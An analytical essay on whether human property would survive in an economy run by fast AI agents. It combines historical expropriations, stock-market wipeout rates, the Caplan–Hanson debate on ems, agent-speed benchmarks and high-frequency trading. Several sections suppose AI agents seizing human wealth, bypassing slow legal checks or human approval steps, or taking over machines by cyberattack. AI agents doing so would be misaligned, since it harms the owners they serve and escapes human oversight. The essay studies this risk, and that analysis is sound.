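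The British were able to negotiate with Aboriginal Tasmanians. From 1830 the colonial government sent George Augustus Robinson to talk to the remaining groups, and he persuaded many to leave for Flinders Island. In 1846 some of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country under an agreement and had not been taken prisoner. By 1847 only 47 people were left at the settlement, although Aboriginal Tasmanians have many descendants today. The Tasmanians had no one who could make the British keep their word, and no legal system that recognized them as owners in the first place.

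### The Indian princes

Assadi contrasts these cases with British India, where some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. Britain was far stronger than any of them, but it left about two fifths of the territory to more than 500 princes. They kept their titles, palaces and revenues and ran most local affairs, while British officials controlled their foreign relations and could overrule them.

Counting only the princes still ruling in India in 1947 overstates how safe they were, because the East India Company had annexed several states in the 1840s and 1850s, sometimes on the ground that a ruler had died without a natural heir. These annexations helped provoke the rebellion of 1857. Most princes stayed loyal or neutral, and in 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect their rights. Britain had found that it could govern cheaply through secure princes. Their property was safe largely because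 they were useful to the stronger side, and it would be hard to say the same of a retired couple in an economy run by AI agents.

After the British left, India absorbed the princes' states and in return guaranteed the princes tax-free annual payments, which it wrote into the constitution of 1950. Parliament amended the constitution 21 years later, in 1971, and stopped the payments.

### Families that recovered

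Some families did well for generations while their society changed, which might suggest that owners are hard to dislodge. In *Intergenerational Mobility in the Very Long Run*, Barone and Mocetti (2021) compared Florentine tax records from 1427 and 2011, matching people by surname because they could not trace family trees that far. People whose surnames ranked high in 1427 still tended to earn more and own more six centuries later, after the Medici, Napoleon and Italian unification.

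The effect on earnings is small. Barone and Mocetti estimated an elasticity of about 0.04, which means a surname whose bearers earned ten times as much as another's in 1427 predicts earnings about 10% higher today. The link for wealth was somewhat stronger. They tried to correct for surnames that died out, but they measured families' relative position and could not tell whether anyone had kept a particular house or farm. Their results are consistent with an owner in 1427 losing almost all of an estate.

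Emancipation gave about four million people in the American South ownership of their own labour. It also wiped out a huge asset in the accounts of white slaveholders, and the Fourteenth Amendment forbade any compensation. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) uses census records to compare households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. Those with more slaves were much poorer than the others by 1870, but their sons had almost caught up by 1900, and their grandsons had caught up completely by 1940.

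Ager and colleagues think that marriages and connections to other elite families helped planter families recover, and found less evidence that the recovery came from business skills passed from father to son. The planters had also kept most of their land. In 1865 the army settled about 40,000 freed people on confiscated plantations, but President Andrew Johnson soon gave most of that land back to its former owners. Within a generation white Southerners had regained control of their state governments and taken the vote from most Black citizens.

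The Chinese Communists tried much harder to stop an old elite from recovering. They took landlords' land, killed many of the owners and later closed schools and universities that might have helped their children. Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020) found in *Persistence through Revolutions* that this equalised wealth and education for a generation. But the grandchildren of the pre-revolutionary elite now earn about 16% more than other people and have spent longer at school. The families had no land left to pass on, so the advantage most likely came from values and skills taught at home and ties among relatives.

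These recoveries are poor evidence that property rights last. The Chinese landlords lost every kind of protection, and their grandchildren prospered by working and studying in a later economy that rewarded it. They could do this because the new rulers were no more capable than the old ones and still needed educated people. If agents did most work better than people, the Columbus couple's grandchildren could not rebuild a lost fortune this way. Their connections might still help, but only to the extent that humans continued to decide who got what.

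### What seizure cost the Soviet state

Assadi's claim that expropriation ruins those who do it rests heavily on War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took grain from peasants, banned private trade and hoped to abolish money. In *An Economic History of the USSR*, Alec Nove put industrial output in 1921 at 31% of its 1913 level and farm output at 60%. Russia produced 4.2 million tons of pig iron in 1913 and about 0.1 million in 1921.

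If expropriation caused the whole fall in industrial output, it destroyed 69% of that output. In the simple model in which AIs weigh a seizure against its costs, a loss that large would deter them from taking even half of all wealth. But Russia also went through a civil war, a blockade, a drought and the end of a world war in those years, and output had already fallen before the Bolsheviks took power. Nobody can say how much of the collapse the attack on property caused. The best evidence that it caused a large part is that output returned to roughly its pre-war level later in the decade, after Lenin reversed course in 1921, let peasants sell their surplus and allowed private trade again.

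After War Communism, Lenin restored enough security for people to work and trade, but the factories' former shareholders got nothing back. War Communism is therefore better evidence about the economic harm from abolishing property in general than about the harm from taking one group's property and then protecting everyone else's.

Japan's land reform shows that that narrower kind of expropriation can do little economic harm. Between 1946 and 1950, under American occupation, the government made landlords sell most of their rented land at fixed prices. Inflation had made the payments almost worthless by the time the landlords received them. The government sold the land to the tenants, who held it securely, and Japan then had two decades of extremely fast growth. Assadi's argument predicts that shopkeepers and the new farm owners would have feared being next, but any such fear does not seem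 to have lasted long.

### Limits on the state and limits on cheats

Owners can lose property to rulers or to other private parties, and economists have tried to measure which does more harm. Acemoglu and Johnson (2005), in *Unbundling Institutions*, separated property rights institutions, which protect citizens against the government and powerful elites, from contracting institutions, which govern deals between ordinary citizens. They measured property rights institutions mainly by how far a country's rules constrain its executive, and contracting institutions by the number of formal steps needed to recover a simple debt, such as a bounced cheque.

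Countries vary widely in how well they enforce contracts. According to World Bank figures that Acemoglu and Johnson quote, collecting a simple commercial debt took 495 days in the Dominican Republic and cost more than four times the average annual income. In New Zealand it took 50 days and cost less than 12% of average income.

Comparing rich and poor countries would not show which institutions matter, because rich countries can afford better courts and may also have better-behaved governments. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore looked for accidents of colonial history that each affected only one kind of institution. Where disease killed many European settlers, colonisers tended to build states that extracted wealth, with few limits on rulers. Whether a colony inherited English or French law affected how formal its courts were. In the data, settler deaths predict how weak the limits on the executive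 are today but not how slow the courts are, and the reverse is true of legal tradition.

In a sample of 51 former colonies, each extra point on a scale of limits on the executive multiplied average income by about 2.7. Strengthening those limits by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much countries differ, raised income by 1.9 standard deviations and investment by 1.2. With limits on the executive held constant, the formality of the courts had no clear effect on income, investment or bank credit.

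Their explanation is that people can work around bad contract law. A lender who expects trouble collecting can charge more interest, demand collateral or deal only with borrowers who have a reputation to lose. But nobody can write a contract that stops the state from seizing property later, because the state enforces the contracts.

The estimated effect is so large that it probably reflects other causes too. Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues (2004), in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?*, pointed out that European settlers brought education as well as limits on rulers. The economist David Albouy later argued that many of the settler death rates were unreliable. The evidence also concerns national wealth, and a country can grow rich while particular owners in it lose everything. But the reasoning about workarounds does not depend on these estimates, and the Cherokees' experience in Georgia fits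 it well.

The couple have two reasons not to dismiss contract law. The first is that Acemoglu and Johnson found it did matter for one outcome, the size of the stock market. Cutting legal formality by one standard deviation increased the value of a country's listed shares, relative to its economy, by half a standard deviation. The second is that people who own small stakes in distant companies have few ways to protect themselves if the courts do not protect them, and the couple hold $400,000 in such stakes.

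The other reason is that a workaround helps only someone who can see the danger and change the terms. A bank can do this, but an Osage ward with a court-appointed guardian could not. A passive owner dealing with much faster agents might be in a position similar to the ward's.

### How often shareholders lost everything

*Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2024* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2024) covers 23 national stock markets from 1900. Investors' returns can be followed without a permanent break in 21 of them. The other two are Russia and China, where communist governments closed the markets with no intention of reopening them. Dimson and colleagues assume that shareholders lost everything in Russia in 1917 and in China in 1949, and add both countries back when their markets reopened in the early 1990s.

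These two losses in 2,714 market-years give a hazard rate of 0.074% a year. The total is 126 years up to the end of 2025 for each of the 21 continuous markets, plus the years before the losses in Russia (18) and China (50). If the rate is constant, a market's chance of at least one total loss in a century is 1 − *e*^(−0.074), or about 7%. This estimate depends a good deal on what counts as a loss and which markets are on the list.

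| Total losses counted | Number | Market-years | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia 1917, China 1949 | 2 | 2,714 | 7% |
| The same, plus Russia 2022 | 3 | 2,777 | 10% |
| Russia 1917, China 1949 and four eastern European markets, with eight more survivors on the list | 6 | 3,823 | 15% |
| Russia 1917, China 1949, Germany 1933, Austria 1938, France 1940 | 5 | 2,714 | 17% |

The table's second estimate includes Russia's second wipeout, which the trade publication Investment Officer listed in its report on the 2026 yearbook. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, foreigners could no longer sell their Russian shares, and index compilers priced those shares at almost nothing. Russian citizens kept theirs, so the loss depended on who owned the shares.

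The 15% estimate adjusts for how the markets were selected. Dimson and colleagues chose their 23 because good data went back to 1900, and all but three are developed markets today. A country whose stock market collapsed was less likely to leave such data. Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Romania are missing, and their communist governments nationalised most industry in the 1940s. Adding only failures would bias the figure in the opposite direction, so the calculation also includes eight markets, among them India, Brazil and Mexico, whose exchanges are more than a century old and where shareholders as a group never lost everything.

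Białkowski and Ronn (2014), in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, would count more losses than that. They argue that property rights were abolished along with civil and human rights in Germany after the Nazis took power, Austria after its annexation and France after its surrender, even where shares later recovered. Once a regime can arbitrarily strip some people of their rights, they reason, nobody's financial assets have dependable purchasing power. The table's last estimate adds these three cases. Their argument seems to overstate what most French shareholders lost, but it is right for Jewish owners, whose property was taken while their neighbours kept theirs.

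With only two events, even the simplest estimate could by chance be anywhere from about 1% to 23%. The events were also not independent, since the revolution in Russia helped bring about the one in China. Both events happened by 1950. Using only the years up to then would give an estimate of 16% per century, but no market in the original group has wiped out its domestic shareholders since.

A reasonable estimate is that shareholders in a single country have a 10% chance per century of losing their shares to expropriation, or about 0.1% a year, though anything from 5% to 20% per century would be defensible. At the 10% rate, the Columbus couple would have a 3% chance of losing their shares this way during a 30-year retirement. They would be more likely to lose money through ordinary bad luck. *Stocks for the long run?* (Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty, 2022) uses records from 39 developed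 countries since 1841 and estimates a 12% chance that a diversified investor would lose money after inflation over 30 years.

The rate leaves out partial losses and losses of other assets. Inflation destroyed the value of German bonds in 1922 and 1923, though every bondholder's title remained valid. Austrian shares survived two world wars but were the worst performers of the 21 continuous markets. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) found that shares beat bonds and short-term government debt in all 21 markets, but this is encouraging only for investors who know in advance that their market will survive.

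More seriously, a national stock market can survive while a particular group of owners loses its property. Lists of markets have no separate entries for the Osage, the Cherokees or Germany's Jews. Humans in an economy run by agents might be such a group, in which case 10% could be far too low. The 10% figure is also not adjusted for the agents' speed.

Falling prices gave investors some warning before a stock market closed, but not much. William Goetzmann and Philippe Jorion compiled a record of 39 markets, including defunct ones. NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), a summary of their working paper, reports that markets that later disappeared fell by 27% in the year before they closed, while those that closed and later recovered fell by 16%. An investor who sold after every fall of that size would also have left many healthy markets.

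### What separated loss from survival

Setting the cases side by side shows that title was often a poor guide to the rest.

| Owners | What they kept | What they lost |
|---|---|---|
| Native Americans under allotment | Title to about a third of the land | Most of the land, its income and control of it |
| Osage headright owners | Title, and royalties on paper | Control, and through it much of the income |
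| Cherokees in Georgia | A court ruling in their favour | All five kinds of protection |
| Russian shareholders after 1917 | Almost nothing | All five |
| German bondholders, 1922–23 | Title and nominal income | Purchasing power and share of wealth |
| Indian princes under Britain | Title, income and some control | Independence and political weight |
| Southern slaveholders after 1865 | Most of their land and local influence | The wealth they had held in slaves |

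Assadi suspects that the degree of expropriation increases with the gap in sophistication between two groups, and that the danger is greatest when a clearly separate and extremely powerful society arrives suddenly. Tasmania and India fit this pattern, but in Russia and China shareholders lost everything to revolutionaries who had no better technology than they did. A wide gap may therefore make expropriation easier, but expropriation can happen without one.

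The survivors more consistently had someone powerful who needed them or belonged to their side. Britain needed the princes, and the planters soon controlled their state governments again. The Cherokees had treaties and the Supreme Court, but neither Georgia nor the president had anything to gain by obeying them. This fits Acemoglu and Johnson's view that limits on those who control the state matter most, provided someone is willing to enforce them.

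The Osage case shows that owners also need to be able to dismiss the people who manage their property. The Osage had better titles and far more valuable assets than almost any other tribe, which only made people more eager to become their guardians.

Investors who spread their money across countries avoided most of the losses. At the end of 1899, Russia made up 5.9% of the world's stock market by value and China 0.34%, so someone who bought every market in proportion would have had about 6% of their money in the two that failed. In a later version of their study, *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Jorion and Goetzmann (1999) found that American shares gained 4.3% a year after inflation between 1921 and 1996, against a median of 0.8% elsewhere. An American who held only American shares did better than one who diversified, but nobody could have known in 1921 which country to choose.

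Spreading wealth across countries worked because a revolution in one country left owners in most others untouched. It would still protect people against a single hostile government, but much less against AI agents working in every country at once, because all markets might then fail together.

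## How the agents' speed changes the risk per year

The estimate that shareholders in one country have a 10% chance per century of losing everything comes from a world where owners and potential robbers lived at the same pace. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by "ems", software copies of human brains. Hanson hoped that shared laws would protect human property from ems, as he had hoped they would from robots. In a 2016 review of the book, Bryan Caplan argued that even a much lower risk per century would not protect people who shared a world with much faster minds.

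### Caplan's calculation

In his review for the economics website Econlib, Caplan supposed that each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity. Since ems would live through millennia in a calendar year, he put the chance per calendar year at around 40%.

Caplan did not show his working, but it can be reconstructed. If humans have a 99.5% chance of keeping their property through one generation, and every generation carries the same risk, their chance of keeping it through 100 generations is 0.995^100, or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of losing it. A hundred generations of 25 years make 2,500 years, so Caplan's figure implies a speed ratio of about 2,500. Hanson himself estimated, in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, that a typical em would run at roughly 1,000 times human speed.

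The table applies the same 0.5% to other speeds, again with 25-year generations.

| Speed ratio | Generations per calendar year | Chance of loss in one year | Chance of loss in a 30-year retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.2% | 6% |
| 100 | 4 | 2% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 18% | 99.8% |

The yearly risk depends heavily on the length of a generation. Hanson expects ems to retire after about a century of experience. If a generation lasts that long, a ratio of 1,000 gives ten generations a year instead of 40, and the yearly risk falls from 18% to 5%. But Caplan's 0.5% per generation is low by historical standards. With 25-year generations, it comes to about 2% per century, while the estimate for national stock markets is 10%. At that higher rate, a ratio of 100 would mean a 10% risk per year.

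Hanson did not dispute the multiplication. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, he replied that he could not offer as much reassurance as Caplan thought he was offering. He had called it "a reasonable hope" that humans would become the retirees of the new world, and he said this was quite different from "don't worry". He added that the age of em might last only a year or two of calendar time and that he could say little about what would follow. "Never mind 'guarantees'", Caplan wrote in his rejoinder on Econlib, and he asked whether the argument was wrong and, if so, why, which Hanson's reply had left open. The reply also gives little reassurance to the Columbus couple, who need their property to last for 30 calendar years.

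Caplan did not predict that ems would rob humans, because he expected people to copy only the most docile brains and thought ems were very unlikely to exist at all. But in a summary of his views, also on Econlib, he wrote that if ems did think like humans, the risk per generation would probably rise. Within a few of their own generations, they would form a separate identity, while humans would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing.

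The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman generalised the point to all digital minds in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023). They wrote that if wars, revolutions and expropriations happened as often in digital time as they historically have in human time, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. They concluded that human security would require "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections".

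### Risks on two clocks

The main dispute is whether upheavals would happen more often per calendar year because the agents run faster. Historical rates can't settle this, because calendar time and human experience have always passed together.

The risk per year may not rise in proportion to the number of decisions made. The world's population has grown about fivefold since 1900, and the number of decisions people make each year has presumably grown with it, yet wars do not seem to have become proportionally more frequent. But a larger population is a poor model of a faster one, because people still take about as long as they did in 1900 to hold a meeting, form an alliance or build up a grievance, and fast agents could do all of these sooner.

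Fast thinking alone is also not enough to raise the risk per year. A society whose members thought 100 times faster than people but acted on their conclusions only once a century would probably have fewer wars than ours. The risk to owners depends on how quickly the steps towards a seizure can happen, and some steps would speed up much more than others.

Agents could bargain over the spoils, look for allies and search for weaknesses in the law much faster than humans do. Their customs and loyalties could also change faster, so a norm of respecting human property might drift as far in a few years as it would in centuries among humans. But elections take place on fixed dates, trials wait for judges and witnesses, and a factory takes months to build however quickly someone designs it. Using physical force also takes time, because it usually requires moving people or machines into place.

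However, the use of force could happen partly at the agents' speed. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a cyberattack could take over robots and other hardware without damaging them. This makes attacking more tempting, because the attacker gains usable assets and does not have to spend time building an army.

The total risk can be written as a sum:

yearly hazard = *w* + *s* × *a*

Here *w* is the yearly hazard from events whose rate doesn't depend on the agents' speed, *a* is the hazard per year of agents' experience, and *s* is the speed ratio. Suppose the two hazards add up to 0.1% a year, roughly the historical rate, when *s* is 1. The next table shows the couple's chance of losing their property over 30 years, depending on how much of that 0.1% comes from *a*.

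| Share on the agents' clock | Speed ratio 10 | Speed ratio 100 | Speed ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 1% | 3% | 6% | 28% |
| 10% | 6% | 28% | 95% |
| Half | 15% | 78% | Over 99% |
| All | 26% | 95% | Over 99% |

At a speed ratio of 10, the couple would be in serious danger only if much of the risk scaled with the agents' speed. At a ratio of 1,000, they would face worse odds with just 1% of the risk scaling this way than they would at a ratio of 10 with all of it doing so. Someone who expects very fast agents and still thinks the couple would be safe therefore has to believe that almost none of the risk scales with the agents' speed, or that agents will be far more peaceful per year of experience than people have been.

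The sum treats the two kinds of risk as separate causes, either of which could dispossess the couple on its own. But many seizures would need a plot and then a physical step. The waiting times would then add up, and the wait for the physical step would limit how much the agents' speed could raise the risk. Suppose that at human speed a successful plot takes 900 years to come about on average, and the chance to carry it out takes another 100. The average total wait is 1,000 years, which matches the historical rate. Agents with a ratio of 100 would cut the wait for a plot to 9 years and the total to 109. Even infinitely fast agents could not cut the total below 100 years, so speed could raise the risk at most about tenfold. If plots and physical events were separate causes, with plots accounting for 90% of the risk, a ratio of 100 would raise it about 90-fold.

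This gives owners a reason to keep some slow steps, such as a waiting period before a transfer becomes final, in any process that could take their property. These steps help only if agents can't bypass them.

Speed could also help agents that wanted to keep the property system, because they could uncover conspiracies and settle disputes as quickly as others could start them. The risk per year of agents' experience could then be much lower than the risk per year of human experience. But if agents experienced 100 years per calendar year and all the risk depended on their experienced time, keeping the couple's 30-year risk below 5% would require a system about 60 times safer per year of experience than national stock markets have been.

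### When nobody knows the hazard

Caplan's calculation applies the same known risk to every generation. In practice nobody would know how stable the property system was, and this uncertainty changes the result.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the system is stable forever and a 50% chance that it has a 1% risk of expropriation per generation. The average risk is 0.5% per generation, the same as Caplan's. But over 100 generations the chance of expropriation is 0.5 × (1 − 0.99^100), or 32%, compared with his 39%. Over 1,000 generations, it is just under 50%, compared with more than 99% under Caplan's assumption. It can never exceed 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the system never fails. Faster agents would make expropriation likely to happen sooner, but they would not raise this limit.

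Most of the risk would then fall in the early years. With a ratio of 1,000 and 25-year generations, the chance of expropriation is 43% in the first five calendar years and 7% in all the years after. Owners would also learn quickly whether their system was stable. If they still held their property after two and a half years, or 100 generations, the chance that it was stable would have risen from 50% to 73%.

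Someone unsure about the hazard should therefore not multiply an average risk by a huge number of generations, as readers of Caplan's argument might. But the ceiling is only as reliable as the belief that a completely stable system is possible. If a "stable" system actually had a hazard of 0.01% per generation, it would have an 11% chance of failing during the couple's retirement with agents at a ratio of 1,000. Years without a failure would also be less reassuring if the hazard were rising, as Caplan thought it might.

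### How far the economy could move while lawmakers debate

Fast growth could weaken owners' protection even if nobody tried to rob them, because legislatures might not respond until long after the changes had happened. Suppose a legislature needs two years to recognise a problem and pass a law. The two years is an assumption, but Ohio's lawmakers were already considering a bill on AI personhood in 2025 and had not passed it by November 2026.

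The size of the economy at the end of those two years depends on how long it takes to double.

| Doubling time | Growth during two years | How quickly lawmakers would have to act to keep today's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 10% | 2 years |
| 1 year | Fourfold | 7 weeks |
| 1 month | About 17 million-fold | 4 days |

The last column measures the delay in economic doublings. At today's growth rate, two years is about an eighth of a doubling. If the economy doubled every month, two years would be 24 doublings, which is more growth than humanity has had since it began farming.

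If Congress spent two years debating a fixed payment worth 10% of average income, and average income doubled each year, the payment would be worth 2.5% of average income when it became law. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting the payment as a percentage of national income. They can write such formulas in advance for problems they foresee, but they would still need time to respond to unforeseen kinds of property or fraud.

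All three doubling times are open to dispute. Hanson uses 15 years for today's world economy, which implies growth of 4.7% a year. That is on the high side, since an economy growing at 3% takes 23 years to double. He forecasts a doubling time of one month for the age of em. He argued in the interview that the time it takes to raise and educate people is a big limit on growth today, whereas ems could copy themselves.

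Caplan quotes two further arguments from Hanson's book. The first concerns a 3D printer that could make about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. The second is that farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster than farming ones. After another jump of similar size, the economy would take between a week and a month to double.

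Caplan calls Hanson's estimate of monthly doubling his "single craziest claim". He thinks hundreds of obstacles would prevent it, from zoning rules to shortages of natural resources. He also thinks slow humans would have to do any essential job that ems did badly. He expects that the economy will never double even in a year, whatever happens with AI, and predicted that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would side with him about monthly doubling. Hanson answered that someone could have raised similar objections before the farming and industrial revolutions. Caplan replied that monthly doubling would mean overcoming an accelerating series of obstacles, not a fixed number.

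Shulman also expects very fast growth once AI can do all human work. The interviewer in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* asked him why economists instead expect bottlenecks to hold it back. An economy that doubled every year would grow at a rate between Hanson's forecast and Caplan's.

Caplan has the stronger argument about monthly doubling, at least if the doubling had to last for two years. That would make the economy about 17 million times larger than today's, and if energy use grew in step with output, it would need about 2,000 times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But six months of monthly doubling would make the economy 64 times larger, and physics does not so obviously rule that out.

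Caplan's scepticism about growth also weakens his argument about expropriation. If zoning, scarce materials and slow humans would hold back building, many of the same obstacles would hold back an army of machines. He measures growth in calendar time but the risk of seizure in time as the ems experience it, and he does not explain why the two should proceed at such different speeds. Seizure could still be faster than growth if agents could take property without building anything, by changing records or gaining control of existing machines.

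### How fast agents work now

How much faster current agents are than humans varies widely from task to task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (last updated in May 2026) that agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on the software tasks they complete. Much of the advantage comes from taking fewer steps, since an agent can often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which covered several occupations, found that agents took 88% less time than people on tasks that both completed, making them between eight and nine times as fast.

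Agents have less of a speed advantage on short tasks when they have to use a computer as people do, through a screen, mouse and keyboard. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed dozens of agent configurations on such work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 90 seconds on a set of short desktop tasks that take people about 112 seconds. On longer professional tasks, it averaged about 15 minutes at a setting that earned 75% of the available marks. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives the median human time for that benchmark as about 1.6 hours, so the agent was roughly six times as fast. Both comparisons are approximate because the agents attempted only some of the tasks used to measure the human times.

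The highest ratios come from building engineering. In *Buildrix*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave agents eight projects that engineers had already completed. The agents averaged 9 minutes per project, while the engineers reported spending 8 to 160 hours, which implies ratios of roughly 50 to 1,000. The agents' work scored 78 out of 100, and the engineers' scored 84. But these results depended on careful instructions. Agents succeeded 5% of the time with the engineers' original requests, and 76% of the time after an AI reviewer had questioned the engineers and rewritten the requests in full. The 9 minutes do not include the time the engineers spent answering the reviewer's questions.

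Agents can also lose their speed advantage as work gets harder. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that in METR's earlier tests, agents often beat people on simple, cheap tasks but fell behind as tasks became harder and budgets larger. Developers can also use extra computing power to make agents' work better rather than faster. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra gained 1.9 points on the longer desktop tasks but took 35% more time. If the most important decisions are worth this extra time, agents may make them at closer to human speed.

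The systems agents work with can also slow them down. Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a much faster connection to the computer it was operating, which cut the computer's share of the time per task from 12.7 seconds to 0.3. But the tasks took longer overall, 99 seconds instead of 90, because the agent often looked at the screen before a program had responded and then had to look again.

People are often the slowest part of a company's work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees. This ratio measures how much the agents worked rather than how fast. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week just to read what their agents produced. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,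 2026), *Fortune*'s account of the study, reports that 80% of the delays in sessions with Anthropic's Claude came from agents waiting for people. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), the software engineer Lorin Hochstein read the same study as showing that agents spent more time waiting than working, but noted that the study did not discuss whether keeping agents busy mattered to the business.

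Even a small amount of human work can limit how much agents speed up a project. Suppose a project takes a person 100 hours, and an agent that works 100 times as fast takes over 90 of them. The agent finishes its part in 54 minutes, but the person still needs 10 hours, so the whole project takes almost 11 hours and is done only about 9 times as fast. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that developers with AI tools write much more code, but their releases of new software do not increase as much. The remaining human work may be the reason.

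For most complete jobs, a ratio of about 10 or less is a reasonable estimate at the end of 2026. At that speed, the risk under Caplan's assumptions is only 0.2% a year, and much of the danger to owners still comes from events that the agents don't speed up. The ratio could rise quickly even if the agents don't improve, because companies can raise it by removing the steps where a person has to read or approve something. Those steps are also where an owner, or someone acting for her, could notice a mistake or a theft. Securities markets removed most of them years ago, and trading programs there already act thousands of times faster than the people whose money they handle.

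## What faster traders have cost slower ones

Shareholders have shared markets with much faster traders for about twenty years. In London in 2015, the quickest trading programs could respond to a message from the stock exchange in 29 millionths of a second. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a light, more than 8,000 times as long. The firms that run these programs, known as high-frequency traders, buy and sell very quickly with their own money and usually end the day owning little. Their faster reactions don't necessarily come with better judgement. If speed alone were enough to strip slow owners of their wealth, the losses should be visible by now.

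### One race in an order book

Most stock exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of traders' open offers to buy or sell, each with a quantity and a price. Suppose the lowest price at which anyone will sell a certain share is $50.01, and the highest price anyone will pay is $49.99. Someone who wants to buy immediately pays $50.01, and someone who wants to sell immediately gets $49.99. The two-cent gap is called the bid-ask spread. Market makers, firms that leave offers on both sides, earn the spread by buying from one person at $49.99 and selling to another at $50.01.

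Suppose a market maker is offering 500 shares at $50.01 when the price of futures on the whole American market jumps in Chicago. Anyone watching both markets can work out that each share is now worth about $50.03. The market maker's program sends a message to cancel its offer, and at almost the same moment three other firms send orders to buy 500 shares at $50.01.

The exchange's computer handles these messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If the first buyer's message arrives 8 millionths of a second before the cancellation, that firm buys 500 shares for two cents less than they are worth each and makes $10. The other two buyers learn that their orders have expired, and the market maker learns that it was too late to cancel.

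Latency arbitrage is profit from trading against an out-of-date price before the market maker who quoted it can change it. The fastest trader wins without knowing anything the others don't. To cover these losses, the market maker has to keep a wider gap between its buying and selling prices, so a pensioner who sells some shares gets a lower price for them even though she took no part in the race.

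### What the races cost

Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so for years researchers could not tell which trades came from races between traders. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used records that Britain's financial regulator obtained from the London Stock Exchange. The records covered about 2.2 billion messages over nine weeks in 2015, including the error messages that losers received. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants competed for the same share at the same price, some succeeded and some failed, and their messages arrived too close together for one to be a response to another.

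The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but the winner's got through the exchange's systems sooner. Races took up less than a twentieth of a second a day for each share but accounted for about 22% of the value traded.

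Six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for 87% of the race losses. They did about 80% of the trading against out-of-date offers but had posted only 42% of those offers, so slower firms lost money to them overall. The six tried to cancel their own offers about 35% of the time when those offers were at stake, while everyone else tried less than 8% of the time. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that slower firms usually learn they have lost before they realise their price is out of date.

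The average race was worth only about £2, and a fifth of races were unprofitable one second later. Total race profits came to 0.42 basis points of the value of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of the value traded outside races. The second figure is more relevant to ordinary investors, who don't race but pay through wider spreads. The paper's abstract rounds the cost to half a basis point.

On a $100,000 trade, these rates come to $4.20 and $5.30. The total cost of trading immediately was just over 3 basis points, or about $30. The researchers estimate that ending the races would cut it by 17%. The result depends on how close together messages must be to count as a race. With a window of 50 millionths of a second, the cost across all trading falls to $2, and with a window of 3 thousandths of a second, it rises to $7.40.

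Applying the London rate to share trading worldwide gives about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion for 2018. This is a rough extrapolation from nine weeks on one exchange. It ignores differences between markets and leaves out bonds, currencies and futures, where similar races take place.

Aquilina and colleagues conclude that ordinary households need not worry about latency arbitrage when they plan for retirement. The Columbus couple would lose about $21 to it if they sold their entire $400,000 index fund, while a fee increase of one basis point would cost them $40 every year. Investors also pay much less to trade than they did when people on trading floors handled their orders. Most of that saving came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms began competing over millionths of a second. Slow investors therefore seem to have gained a lot from automation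 but little from the later race.

### Large orders are easier to exploit

A household can usually buy all the shares it wants at the best price on offer. A pension fund that wants $2 million of one company's shares has to split its order into small pieces and trade them over several hours, and the price tends to rise as it buys. Investors measure the cost of this rise as the gap between the average price they paid and the price when they started. If other traders notice the pattern of small orders, they can buy too and push the price up further.

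*High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2017) examines 5,136 large orders in Swedish shares from four large investors. The average order was worth $2.2 million and took 156 trades over a little more than four hours. The exchange published who had traded, so van Kervel and Menkveld could follow ten high-frequency firms by name.

At first these firms sold to the large buyers, which held the price down. But when an order lasted more than about seven hours, they began buying too. The firms did not switch from selling to buying in comparison periods with similar market conditions but no large order from the four investors, which suggests they had worked out what the investor was doing.

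In a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Menkveld reported that large orders cost 14 basis points on average. The cost was below 10 when the fast traders took the other side and 22 when they traded in the same direction. The difference is more than $120 on a $100,000 trade, over twenty times the cost of latency arbitrage.

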